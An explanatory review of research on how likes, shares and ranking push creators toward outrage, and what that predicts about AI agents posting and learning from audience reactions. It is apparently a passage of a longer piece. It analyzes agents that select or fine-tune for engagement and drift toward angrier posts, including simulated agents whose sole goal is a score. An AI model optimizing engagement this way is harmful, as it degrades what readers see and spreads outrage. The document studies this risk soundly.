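# What creators' responses to engagement metrics predict about AI agents that learn from live audiences

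## How engagement metrics feed back into what is posted

An engagement metric is a count of audience reactions to a post, such as likes, shares, comments, clicks or time spent watching. Social media platforms use these counts to decide which posts to show, and also display them to whoever wrote the post. Creators, meaning people or organisations that post regularly for an audience (including politicians and newsrooms), can therefore see which posts did well and make more like them. Critics worry that this favours moral outrage, which is anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation joined with blame or a wish to punish, and sensationalism, which is exaggerating or dramatising content to win attention at the expense of accuracy or proportion.

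AI agents that write and publish posts by themselves and can read the reactions can now take the creator's role. People have been posting and seeing reactions for well over a decade, leaving a large record of their behavior. How well that record predicts agents' behavior depends on how the feedback loop between metrics and posts works, and on which part of it caused the changes that researchers observed.

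### One post round the loop

When a creator publishes a short post about a local housing dispute, it joins far more posts than anyone can read, so the platform ranks them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual method, engagement-based ranking. A model learns from logs of past behaviour to predict how likely each user is to engage with each item, and the feed lists the items from the highest predicted score down.

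The prediction normally covers several reactions at once. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, who work mostly at Kuaishou, the company behind the short-video app Kwai, give the general form of the score for user $u$ and item $i$:

$$f_{ui} = \sum_m w_m s_{ui}^m$$

Here $s_{ui}^m$ is the prediction for reaction $m$ (such as a like, a share or minutes watched), and $w_m$ is the weight the platform gives it. The ranking code that X published in 2026 uses a formula of the same form. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the code predicts fifteen reactions, including replies, reposts, blocks, mutes and reports, and combines the predictions into one weighted score.

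The weight a ranking system gives each kind of engagement can strongly affect which posts rank highest. In a hypothetical example, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A quarrelsome post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so it ranks higher.

People's reactions to the housing post feed the ranking system and also reach the author as feedback. *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025) treats this double role as the source of the metrics' power over behaviour. Posts with early engagement tend to get more exposure, and so more engagement. This makes the final count hard to learn from, because it partly reflects how many people the ranking showed the post to, as well as what the audience liked.

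On YouTube, a channel owner can see views, watch time, the share of people who clicked after seeing the thumbnail, average viewing time and, if the channel earns money, estimated revenue. A separate tab offers ideas for new videos by showing what viewers across the site are searching for. YouTube's *Get an overview of channel performance* adds that creators can compare results over 60 minutes and 48 hours, and may get a comparison with the channel's "typical performance" and an explanation of why views are up or down. Kwai shows its creators less. They cannot see watch time, an important signal of viewer satisfaction there, so, as Chen and colleagues observe, it cannot affect the creators' own satisfaction. A platform can therefore rank posts by one metric while its creators learn from another.

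With all this in view, the creator writes the next post.

Some platforms also tune the feedback to get people to post more. LinkedIn is an early and unusually explicit example. *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019) modelled the chance that a LinkedIn member would post in the coming week, given the reactions they had received over the past month. It defined the member's feedback sensitivity as the amount that one more reaction would raise that chance. Each extra reaction added less than the one before, and monthly visitors were more sensitive than daily visitors.

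LinkedIn multiplied this measure of the author's sensitivity by the reader's chance of reacting. The feed's ranking score became a weighted sum of that product and the post's value to the reader. If a single like might bring an author back, their post therefore ranked higher in the feeds of people likely to like it. An earlier, cruder version had raised the number of creators who came back from one week to the next by about 5%. The new version got more contributors a response, but its further 3.5% gain in returning creators could easily have been due to chance.

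Kwai's result is clearer. Chen and colleagues built a system that picks 200 suitable users for each new video and raises the video's score in their feeds. It gives likes and comments extra weight because the creator can see them. By the end of a 21-day experiment, 2.9% more creators were uploading on a given day. Both companies counted posts and posters, though, and people who post more often because of likes don't necessarily post angrier things.

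### Four ways a platform can become angrier

Suppose the posts people see on a platform are angrier this year than last. An obvious explanation is adaptation, meaning that individual accounts changed what they post because of feedback. For example, the owner of an account about housing might have tried a furious post, seen it do better than the calm ones, and written more like it.

A creator might also start posting angrily without receiving any likes, simply from reading other angry posts. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) call this norm learning in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. People observe what is normal among their peers and match it. Visible counts make imitating others harder to distinguish from adapting to likes, since a creator can also see the likes on a rival's post. In an experiment by Wu and Zhao, participants who saw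 popularity scores next to comments conformed more to the popular choice.

What gets posted can also shift through composition change, where different accounts join, leave or gain reach while no single account changes. If 10 of 100 equally active accounts post angrily and 20 more angry accounts arrive, the angry share goes from 10% to 25%, although no account has learned anything. Something like this happened on Reddit. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) analysed 5.1 billion comments over 14 years and found a sharp rise in political polarization around the 2016 US election. New and newly political users accounted for a disproportionate part of the rise, and individual users rarely became more polarized. The study measured polarization by which communities people commented in, so it could have missed changes in tone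 within a community. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen*, a 2023 study, examined tone and reported that hostility toward the other side among right-leaning Reddit users peaked between 2016 and 2020, mainly because of new users who joined one pro-Trump forum, and fell after Reddit banned the forum.

Ranking can show readers more anger, even when the same accounts write the same posts, by moving angry posts to the top of the feed above calm ones. Attention is so concentrated at the top of a ranked list that small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility, as De Pasquale and colleagues note.

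Forecasting an AI agent's behaviour requires evidence of how a learner responds to its own feedback, and only adaptation, in which somebody receives feedback and then changes, provides it directly. Composition change and ranking can make a whole platform angrier even if nobody on it changes in response to feedback. They still matter for a population of agents, since an operator who shuts down unpopular accounts and copies popular ones is deliberately producing composition change, but they can't be used to estimate how one agent responds to one more like. Imitation involves learning from other accounts, so an account that copies its neighbours could behave identically if its own like counts were hidden.

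Following the same accounts over time can show whether users change, but not by itself why. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) examined nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia. On Reddit, the most active users were more toxic than others from their first comment, which suggests that the difference came from who they were rather than from what the site did to them. But individuals also changed. Before about 2013, users grew less toxic the longer they stayed, and after that they grew more toxic. This is drift, a lasting change in an account's content from any cause. Calling it adaptation would require evidence linking the change to the reactions each user got.

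### Rewards and surprises

The usual theory of adaptation is reinforcement learning, in which a learner's own actions become more frequent when they bring reward. The term refers both to a psychological account of how animals and people learn and to a family of methods for training AI systems, which is partly why the comparison between creators and agents is tempting.

In the standard version, the size of a reward matters less than how surprising it is. The reward prediction error is the difference between the feedback a post got and the feedback its author had come to expect. If $V$ is the expected number of likes and $R$ the number received, then

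$$\delta = R - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far one result shifts the expectation.

Suppose a creator expects 10 likes for any post, calm or angry, and has a learning rate of 0.5. An angry post gets 30 likes, so the error is +20 and the creator now expects 20 likes from angry posts. A second angry post also gets 30, so the error is +10 and the expectation rises to 25. A third raises it to 27.5. The creator still expects only 10 likes from calm posts and so increasingly chooses angry ones, though each success raises the expectation by less than the last. If the audience then tires and an angry post gets 20 likes, the error is −7.5, whereas the same 20 likes would have given an error of +10 at the start.

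Brady and colleagues applied the same idea to Twitter users. They treated the average feedback that a user's outraged posts had received over the previous seven days as the expected feedback, and subtracted it from the most recent day's feedback. YouTube's comparison with "typical performance" does much the same subtraction for the creator.

People may respond to likes by changing when they post without changing how they write. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander et al., 2021) modelled the time between posts. In the model, posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes, and people miss more when likes are plentiful. The model therefore predicts that people who get more likes will post sooner. For about 70% of the 2,039 Instagram users in the study, it explained the timing of posts better than a model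 without learning. Likes therefore seem to act as rewards for most people, but this result doesn't show whether they also affect what people write.

### How an AI agent can learn from an audience

An agent can enter the loop in ways that differ in what changes and how long the change lasts.

Under best-of-n selection, the agent (or its operator) produces $n$ versions of a post and keeps the one that gets, or is predicted to get, the most engagement. Human creators already do this. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can upload up to three titles or thumbnails, and YouTube shows them to viewers at the same time and keeps the one with the highest watch time. The method can only choose among the drafts it is given, and each additional draft helps less. If the engagement that drafts would draw follows a bell curve, the best of 5 lies on average about 1.2 standard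 deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 only about 2.5. Still, consistently selecting angrier drafts will make the account's posts angrier, even though the underlying AI model has not changed.

An agent can also keep past results in its memory or its prompt, the text it receives as instructions. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) uses such a prompt for agents in a simulated social network. The prompt includes the score from the agent's best round so far and a summary of what the agent did in that round, and it sets raising that score as the agent's only goal. A single good result can therefore affect the very next post. Deleting the record also removes its effect, unless the effect persists through the agent's later posts.

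Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, so it changes every account that runs on that model. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) fine-tuned models on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues used a live audience, meaning real people on a working platform. They compared past Facebook ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with more clicks per view as better. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores ad text. They then adjusted the writing model to produce higher-scoring text, with penalties for excessive length and for straying too far from the original model. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those given the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model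 trained only to imitate good ads.

That system combines the methods. Clicks have already shaped the model that generates the ad texts. Advertisers can then choose up to five versions of an ad, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever performs best. The system is not an AI agent in the sense used here, because advertisers decide which texts to run.

### What would have to be alike

If an AI agent received the same reactions to the same kinds of post as a human creator, would its next posts change in the same direction and by a similar amount?

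Evidence about human creators can predict how an agent will respond to engagement metrics only if audiences reward the same things whoever the author is, and the agent treats the metric as a reward in roughly the way people do. Readers who enjoy a neighbour's fury about housing may not share the same words from an account they know to be automated. Human creators want likes, but they also have friends, employers and some sense of what they would be ashamed to post. The agents in *Learning to Make Friends* had a score and an instruction to raise it. Another agent might firmly refuse, after training, to insult anyone, however many likes an insult would bring, in which case the evidence from humans would overstate the danger.

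For the comparison with people to hold, pace and effort would also have to be similar. In Lindström and colleagues' model, effort spaces out people's posts, but a machine that can write a hundred drafts in a minute expends almost none. A fine-tuned model can also learn from the results of thousands of accounts at once, while a person mostly has one.

An agent can be expected to post more outrage if its audience engages more with outrage, it is able and willing to write it, and it moves, at any speed, toward whatever got more engagement last time. Predicting how far and how fast it will move also requires it to be similar to human creators in its learning rate, the effort of posting, the range of its drafts and its competing goals. An agent's designer can set any of these far outside the human range.

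## Models of creators who compete for engagement

Formal models let researchers change one feature of a creator's situation, such as how much effort a post takes, hold the rest fixed, and work out how posts would change. The results are sometimes counterintuitive. For example, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) found in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that, under some conditions, the quality of content falls when a platform makes its metric harder to game.

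### A contest between quality and gaming

In their game, two or more creators each make one post, without seeing what the others are making. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, which takes effort and which readers like, and an amount of gaming, meaning tricks that raise engagement but make the post less pleasant to read, such as a clickbait headline or offensive wording. A post can have plenty of both. In the paper's main example, which is loosely based on retweets, a post with quality $q$ and gaming $g$ has

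$$\text{cost} = q + \gamma g, \qquad \text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{reader's benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + u_0.$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the effort that a unit of gaming takes relative to a unit of quality, $t$ is the reader's tolerance for gaming, and $u_0$ is the value a reader gets from a post with neither gaming nor quality. A unit of gaming adds as much engagement as a unit of quality but takes less effort. For example, adding an insult to a tweet takes a few words, while checking the tweet's facts can take hours.

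A reader then arrives. The platform ignores any post that would leave the reader worse off than not reading, and shows the remaining post with the highest engagement score. That post's creator wins a prize worth 1. All the creators incur their costs, including those whose posts nobody saw.

In an equilibrium, no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. If a creator always published the same post, a rival could take the whole prize with one that was only slightly more engaging. Creators in equilibrium therefore randomize between posts that take almost no effort and posts that take as much effort as the prize is worth.

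The simplest case has two creators and readers who all have $t = 1$ and $u_0 = 0$, so they put up with one unit of gaming per unit of quality. Gaming is the cheaper way to climb the ranking, so both creators use as much as readers will bear. That makes $g = q$, and a post costs $q(1+\gamma)$. In equilibrium each creator's $q$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $1/(1+\gamma)$. The reader sees the higher of the two draws, which on average is two-thirds of the maximum:

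$$\text{average quality seen} = \frac{2}{3(1+\gamma)}.$$

When gaming takes no effort, this is 0.67. When gaming takes half as much effort as quality, it is 0.44, and it approaches 0.33 as the two come to take equal effort. Creators keep gaming even as it gets harder, because a rival who kept doing it would outrank them if they stopped, and this leaves them less effort for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of creators, as long as all readers are equally tolerant and $u_0$ isn't too low. They suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them.

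Raising the penalty for gaming reduces outrage in this example, but it also reduces quality. The amount of gaming equals the level of quality, so lowering the penalty from 0.5 to 0 raises the average amount of both that readers see by half.

AI might reduce only the effort that gaming takes, in which case the game predicts posts that are both better and more sensational. If AI cuts the effort for both quality and gaming to a tenth, the range of posts becomes ten times as wide, and average quality and average gaming rise tenfold. These increases have no limit as the effort approaches zero. The game has an equilibrium of this kind only if posts with very high quality or gaming take prohibitive effort, so it has none when content takes no effort to make.

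Readers gain little from this competition, because creators add gaming until a post is barely worth reading. If the platform picked posts at random, neither effort nor gaming would be rewarded, so creators would post the bare minimum, which is worth $u_0$ to readers. Readers would therefore be better off with random selection when $u_0$ is positive.

The encouraging result about quality also depends on readers being alike. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which gaming takes no effort and $N$ groups of readers differ widely in how much of it they tolerate. A creator can realistically win only one group, so has little reason to put in effort worth much more than $1/N$ of the prize. Readers then see an average quality of at most $1/N$, compared with two-thirds if the platform could rank by quality directly. Real audiences surely differ in how much anger they will put up with, so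 this seems the more relevant case for AI agents that can produce outrage with almost no effort.

The paper's test on real data is weak. The model predicts that posts with more gaming also have more quality, because quality makes readers tolerate the gaming. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, measuring gaming by readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of favourites. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. But favourites are themselves an engagement metric, so the correlations could mean only that anger attracts favourites.

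The game also assumes that readers can judge a post before reading it, that creators know from the start what readers like, and that nobody learns from feedback.

### People competing with free AI content

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models creators who each choose between making content by hand and using generative AI at no cost. Creators split the available attention in proportion to their output, adjusted for quality. The AI's output depends on how much human work it has to learn from. On a single topic, the creators with the highest costs for manual work switch to AI first. If the number of creators grows much faster than the available attention, the share using AI approaches 100%, and only a few very efficient people still work by hand. In simulations with more capable AI, each of those few produced more than before because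 their weaker human rivals had stopped competing with them.

With several topics, the contest may never settle. In an example from Yao and colleagues, one of two creators switches to AI, and the other responds by putting in less effort. The AI then has less human work to learn from, so the first creator goes back to manual work, and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) also models differences in subject matter. A creator can pay to make something in their own niche or get a free AI post whose subject they don't choose. Posts earn more on subjects with many readers and few competing posts. In the model, most creators choose AI, which leaves some subjects with too many posts and others with too few, and total engagement falls.

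In both models, the mix of content on a platform changes as AI output replaces human work. The AI doesn't adapt to likes, and neither model includes outrage. If an AI system's default tone were calmer than that of the people it displaced, the same process would make a platform calmer.

More content also makes feedback less reliable. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) draw on their own experience of producing videos to model a platform that tries each new video on 100 viewers and promotes the successful ones to 500 and then 2,500. The attention available for these trials is fixed, so each video gets fewer trial viewers as supply grows. At first, 5% of new videos are good, and nearly all of those that reach the top level are good until supply has tripled. At ten times the original supply, only about 12% of the videos at the top are good, because luck decides most of the trials. If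 the extra videos are all designed to do well in the trials, the share falls to 7% by the time supply triples.

Zou and Xu made up the parameters for illustration. When they halved or doubled them one at a time, the supply at which good videos became a minority at the top ranged from about 3 to 40 times the original. An agent learning from its own trials would face the same problem, because its competitors' posts would use up the attention it needs to find out what works.

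### Keeping the best of n drafts

Best-of-n selection needs no competitors and no equilibrium, so its effect is easier to calculate. Let $A$ be the outrage in a draft and $X$ the engagement it would get, both measured in standard deviations from the average draft. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, then

$$A = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is the part of outrage that has nothing to do with engagement. Choosing the draft with the highest $X$ leaves $Z$ at zero on average. The expected outrage of the chosen draft is therefore

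$$r\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

The third column below gives the rise for $r = 0.2$. The last column gives the rise when the $n$ drafts share one test audience.

| Drafts ($n$) | Engagement of the best ($m_n$) | Rise in outrage | Rise with a shared test audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
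| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

A rise of 0.31 is modest, since a post at that level is angrier than about 62% of the drafts the same model normally writes. Going from 10 drafts to 100 adds 0.19, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.15. The gains shrink because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly, so $m_n$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

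The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. Immorlica and colleagues found lower correlations on Twitter, but they compared tweets by different people, whereas best-of-n compares drafts by one author. Tests that show readers several headlines for the same story are closer to the best-of-n comparison.

An agent that tests its drafts on real people has to divide its test audience among them. The last column is based on the assumption that showing one draft to the whole audience would measure its engagement with a noise variance equal to 1% of the true variance between drafts. Dividing the audience among $n$ drafts multiplies the noise variance by $n$, so the correlation between outrage and *measured* engagement falls to $r/\sqrt{1+0.01n}$. The rise in outrage peaks at around 50 drafts. With 1,000 drafts, noise mostly determines which one wins, and the rise is smaller than with 10. An agent can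 avoid this limit by predicting engagement with a model instead of measuring it, but errors in its predictions then take the place of the noise.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of selecting a rare kind of post depends on how often the underlying model writes one and on the number of drafts. If the model writes a particular kind of rant with probability $p$, the best of $n$ drafts will be such a rant with probability at most $np$. For a one-in-a-million rant and 1,000 drafts, that is at most one in a thousand.

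An operator can add restraint by choosing the draft with the highest $X - \lambda A$, which means giving up $\lambda$ standard deviations of engagement to avoid one standard deviation of outrage. The expected rise becomes

$$\frac{r-\lambda}{\sqrt{1-2\lambda r+\lambda^2}}\;m_n.$$

With $r = 0.2$, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 roughly halves the rise, and setting it to 0.2 removes it, however many drafts there are. If engagement rewards outrage only weakly, a small penalty on outrage is enough to prevent the rise, provided the operator can measure outrage accurately.

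### What happens over many rounds

If an agent starts afresh for every post and picks the best of 10 drafts, its posts will be 0.31 standard deviations angrier than its average draft, and will stay at that level. Drift continues only if the winning draft affects the next batch, for example because the agent keeps it in its prompt or its operator uses it for fine-tuning. Let $h$ be the share of the winner's extra outrage that the next batch inherits. After $K$ rounds the average draft has moved by

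$$K\,h\,r\,m_n.$$

Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much a herd will change in each generation. With $r = 0.2$, $h = 0.5$ and 10 drafts a round, ten rounds (100 drafts in total) move the average draft by about 1.5 standard deviations. Picking once from 100 drafts gives a shift of only 0.5. An agent that learns a little after every post can therefore drift much further than one that chooses each post from many drafts but learns nothing from the results.

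*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows this kind of accumulation in an image generator. As researchers repeatedly retrained it on the outputs that scored highest for preference, it produced more and more images of aeroplanes, the most preferred of its ten classes.

The sum can't grow like this indefinitely, and the assumption that $r$ stays the same is the most likely to fail first. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds in which one AI model ranked documents and another rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked ones to resemble the winners. A third model judged quality. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be somewhat better. By the end, this correlation had fallen in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.07. For general web documents, it fell from 0.20 to about 0.10. Rewriting documents to resemble random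 targets instead reduced the correlation less or not at all. The ranking model never changed, so the shift came from changes in the documents.

*CHASE* measured document quality, not outrage, and that quality barely changed in several of the areas. Still, a correlation that can halve in 20 rounds of rewriting isn't a safe basis for forecasting hundreds of rounds.

The bell curve is also doubtful, because on most platforms a few posts get far more likes than a normal distribution would allow. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies selection for higher and higher scores when each score is the sum of a trait and independent noise. If the noise has a much heavier tail than the trait, meaning that extreme values are far more common, the average trait among those selected eventually falls back to its original level, because the top scorers are merely lucky. If the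 noise is light-tailed and the trait has no upper limit, that average keeps rising.

If posts go viral mainly by chance, an agent that copies only its most viral posts might learn less outrage than one that copies its moderately successful posts. But if anger makes posts go viral, the most viral posts will be angry, and the normal formula will underestimate the drift toward outrage.

Extra drafts are also more worthwhile when engagement is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound on the best draft's engagement that grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $n$ is the number of drafts and $\theta$ is 2 for a normal distribution and smaller for heavier tails. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises the bound by 73% when $\theta$ is 2 and triples it when $\theta$ is 1.

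### Audiences that change too

The models so far assume that audiences have fixed tastes. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026), viewers adapt along with creators. Creators choose high or low effort, and viewers either watch whatever comes up or spend effort seeking out the good items. Both groups gradually copy whichever choice is doing better.

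This can correct itself. When poor content spreads, searching becomes more worthwhile, so more viewers do it, and effort starts to pay again. Quality then swings up and down by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. But effort and selective viewing both die out, whatever the starting point, if

$$m\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\,d < c,$$

where $m$ is the number of items, $\sigma$ the fraction that a viewer has time for, $d$ the extra benefit of a good item over a poor one, and $c$ the cost of searching. With 20 items, time for half of them and $d = 1$, the left side is 5, so a search cost of 10 means collapse. Chujyo and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that generative AI could push platforms towards collapse by making good content harder to pick out.

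It's unclear how much of this applies to posts that provoke outrage. In the model, all viewers get less from low-quality items, so they have a reason to avoid them. But some people enjoy posts that attack the other side. Chujyo and colleagues leave sensational and partisan content for future work.

Readers can also punish a particular source. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2025) models competing news outlets. In the model, false stories can win engagement in the short term, but they damage the outlet's credibility and eventually drive away some of its audience. A newspaper has to bear that loss, but someone running AI agents might just open a new account, in which case the punishment would have little effect.

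Engagement can also depend on a creator's reputation. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* models a news source that chooses whether its next story will be true or false based on whether its last one was true and how much engagement it got. Readers consider the source's past accuracy when deciding whether to engage. The paper argues that engagement with false stories therefore doesn't show whether readers want them. The same caution applies to $r$, because the reward for an angry post may depend on what its author posted before.

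### What has to be measured

None of these models can establish that audiences reward outrage, or by how much, because the modelers chose the numbers. Changing one assumption can also reverse a conclusion, as it did when Immorlica and colleagues let readers differ in tolerance. Finding an equilibrium doesn't show whether an account would take a week or ten years to reach it.

For one account that learns from its own results, the pieces fit together roughly as

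$$\text{change in outrage after } K \text{ rounds} \approx h\,m_n \sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \lambda),$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation in round $k$ and $\lambda$ is small. Evidence about people and AI agents can help to fill in six factors:

- How strongly engagement rewards outrage ($r$). The useful comparison is between angrier and calmer posts by the same author on the same subject, since angry authors may simply have more followers.
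- The number of versions tried ($n$), counting only those that somebody tests or scores before choosing. Variants that nobody compares add nothing.
- The speed of learning, which combines the share of a success that carries over into later posts ($h$) with the number of rounds in a week or a month.
- The cost per post, including computing, checking and any fees. It limits both the number of versions and the number of rounds, and the actual costs of AI content show how far those limits have moved.
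- Restraint ($\lambda$), which is the engagement a creator will give up to avoid posting outrage. A flat refusal to write certain things removes those drafts altogether.
- How audiences respond over time, which decides whether $r_k$ shrinks as readers tire of anger or leave, or grows as calmer readers leave and the angry ones remain.

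## Long-run records of what people posted and the reactions they got

Researchers can use old posts and their like counts to estimate $r$, how strongly engagement rewards outrage. If the records cover the same accounts for months or years, researchers can also check whether people posted more outrage after their earlier outrage got many likes.

### Which posts get the most reactions

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Posts got 67% more shares on average for each word that referred to the other political side, such as an opposing politician's name (41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress). They got 14% more shares for each word expressing negative emotion, while words about the poster's own side made no reliable difference.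 On Facebook, the number of "angry" reactions also roughly doubled with each word about the other side.

The 67% figure doesn't measure how much outrage increases sharing, because a post can name an opponent without attacking them. One of the most shared posts from liberal news outlets only announced Donald Trump's impeachment. The analysis adjusted for followers, links and pictures, but it still compared different accounts posting about different things, so a politician who added an opponent's name to a tweet about road repairs might not get more shares.

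Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, measured tone more directly. They scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely a reader is to find a text rude or disrespectful. Their model, which adjusted for differences in politicians' popularity, implied that a tweet scoring 100 would get ten times as many retweets and eight times as many likes as one scoring 0.

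Few tweets scored near 100. The average was about 13, with a standard deviation of about 10. The model uses the logarithm of retweets, so the tenfold difference over 100 points means that a tweet one standard deviation ruder than usual gets about 26% more retweets.

That gives a rough idea of $r$, with rudeness standing in for outrage. If a politician's retweets typically vary by a factor of five in either direction, which is only a guess, the correlation between rudeness and the logarithm of retweets is

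$$\frac{\log 1.26}{\log 5} \approx 0.14,$$

somewhat below the 0.2 in the earlier examples. It also changed over time. In 2009 the rudest possible tweet would have got about twice as many retweets as the politest, and by 2019 nearly fifteen times as many. With the same guess about spread, $r$ rose from about 0.04 to 0.17 in ten years.

When Frimer and colleagues showed tweets to people outside Twitter, those people tended to prefer the tweets that had received fewer likes. Rude tweets reach more readers because users retweet them, often for entertainment, so they get more likes in total but fewer per retweet. An AI agent that learns from total likes would still learn to be rude.

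On Reddit, rudeness seems to have the opposite effect. *The Language of Approval* (2025) covers 11 million posts in 100 Reddit communities and adjusts for the author's reputation, the timing and the community. Toxic language, overcomplicated language and a tentative style all reduced the rewards a post received. Part of the reason may be that Reddit's readers can vote a post down as well as up. An agent that learned from likes on Twitter could therefore become ruder, while one that learned from votes on Reddit could become less rude.

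### Outrage from one day to the next

Brady and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 Twitter users to find out whether people respond to these rewards. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in 2018, and the researchers chose them as a politically engaged group. The rest, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane in 2017.

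The researchers trained a classifier to recognise outrage because 12.7 million tweets were too many to read. It learned from 26,000 tweets about five controversies, each of which human annotators had labelled as moral outrage or not. The trained classifier labelled tweets about as reliably as expert annotators. Its labels correlated only weakly (0.11) with those of a classifier for general negative sentiment, so it was detecting something more specific than negativity.

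The researchers then used a lagged regression to predict how many outraged tweets a user would post on a given day from the likes and shares that the previous day's outrage had received. They adjusted for how often the user tweeted, how many followers they had, whether their tweets contained links or pictures, how much outrage they had posted in the past week, and what feedback that outrage had received. They also adjusted for feedback on the user's other tweets, because people who get more likes tend to tweet more of everything.

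If feedback for outrage doubled, users posted 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. For example, someone who usually gets 5 likes and shares per tweet, and gets 10 for an outraged one, would go from 4 outraged tweets a day to about 4.1.

Brady and colleagues call this effect small but say it could add up over time, especially for political leaders, whose feedback can jump by much more than 100%. However, the effect would keep adding up only if the feedback kept rising. If a user's likes double once and stay at the new level, the regression predicts one increase of roughly 2 to 3%, plus whatever carries over from having posted more the day before, rather than a further 2 to 3% every day.

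The same pattern could appear without any learning. If a scandal breaks on Monday, angry tweets about it get more likes because many people are following the story, and people tweet angrily again on Tuesday because the story is still running. Brady and colleagues controlled for events on particular days and still found the pattern. That accounts for national news, but probably not for a story that matters only to one user's circle, such as a dispute at a local school.

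New users joining Twitter can't explain the result either, since the study followed a fixed set of people. Lasting differences between those people might contribute, because someone who is good at expressing outrage will both post more of it and get more likes for it. Adjusting for the past week's outrage should remove much of this effect.

People also tend to return to normal after an unusual day (regression to the mean). A user who normally writes two outraged tweets a day and writes nine on Monday will probably write fewer on Tuesday, however many likes the nine received. If people's angriest days are also the days when they get the most likes for outrage, likes will seem to be followed by less outrage, and the regression analysis could underestimate how much people learn.

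Feedback influenced people less if they had a longer history of tweeting. Brady and colleagues suggest that those users had already made their larger adjustments. If so, new users, including every AI agent at the start, could change considerably faster than the average user in the study.

Feedback also mattered less in ideologically extreme networks, which the researchers identified by estimating the politics of 27 million followers and followed accounts. Users in those networks posted more outrage to begin with, even after allowing for their own politics. They may have learned from other people's tweets that outrage was normal there, which left less to learn from likes. But people choose whom to follow, so users who were already angry may have chosen to follow other angry users.

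The researchers also tested whether users respond to surprising feedback, measured as reward prediction error. When feedback for outrage was above the past week's average, users in both groups posted more outrage the next day. When it was below average, the Kavanaugh group posted less, but the United group showed no reliable change. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice extra likes more easily than missing ones. If so, people might adopt outrage quickly when it succeeds but give it up slowly when it fails. An AI agent that reads the exact count would detect both equally well, so it might abandon outrage faster than a person would when likes fell.

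Brady and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so they ran two further studies as experiments.

### Hateful posts on Parler and Gab

Tests on other platforms have given less consistent results. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) analysed 110 million messages from 2018 to 2021 on Parler, a lightly moderated platform popular with American conservatives. According to this theory, people post hate mainly to win approval from like-minded readers, so upvotes on a hateful post should lead to more hate.

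On Parler, the relationship between upvotes and later hate depended on the time period. The more upvotes a hateful post got, the less likely its author's next post was to be hateful, but the more likely the author was to post hate the following week. Similarly, upvotes on comments on other people's posts predicted less hate in the next comment but more toxicity over the next week and month. Parler also allowed downvotes on comments, and these weakened the positive relationship between upvotes and later toxicity over periods of a week to three months.

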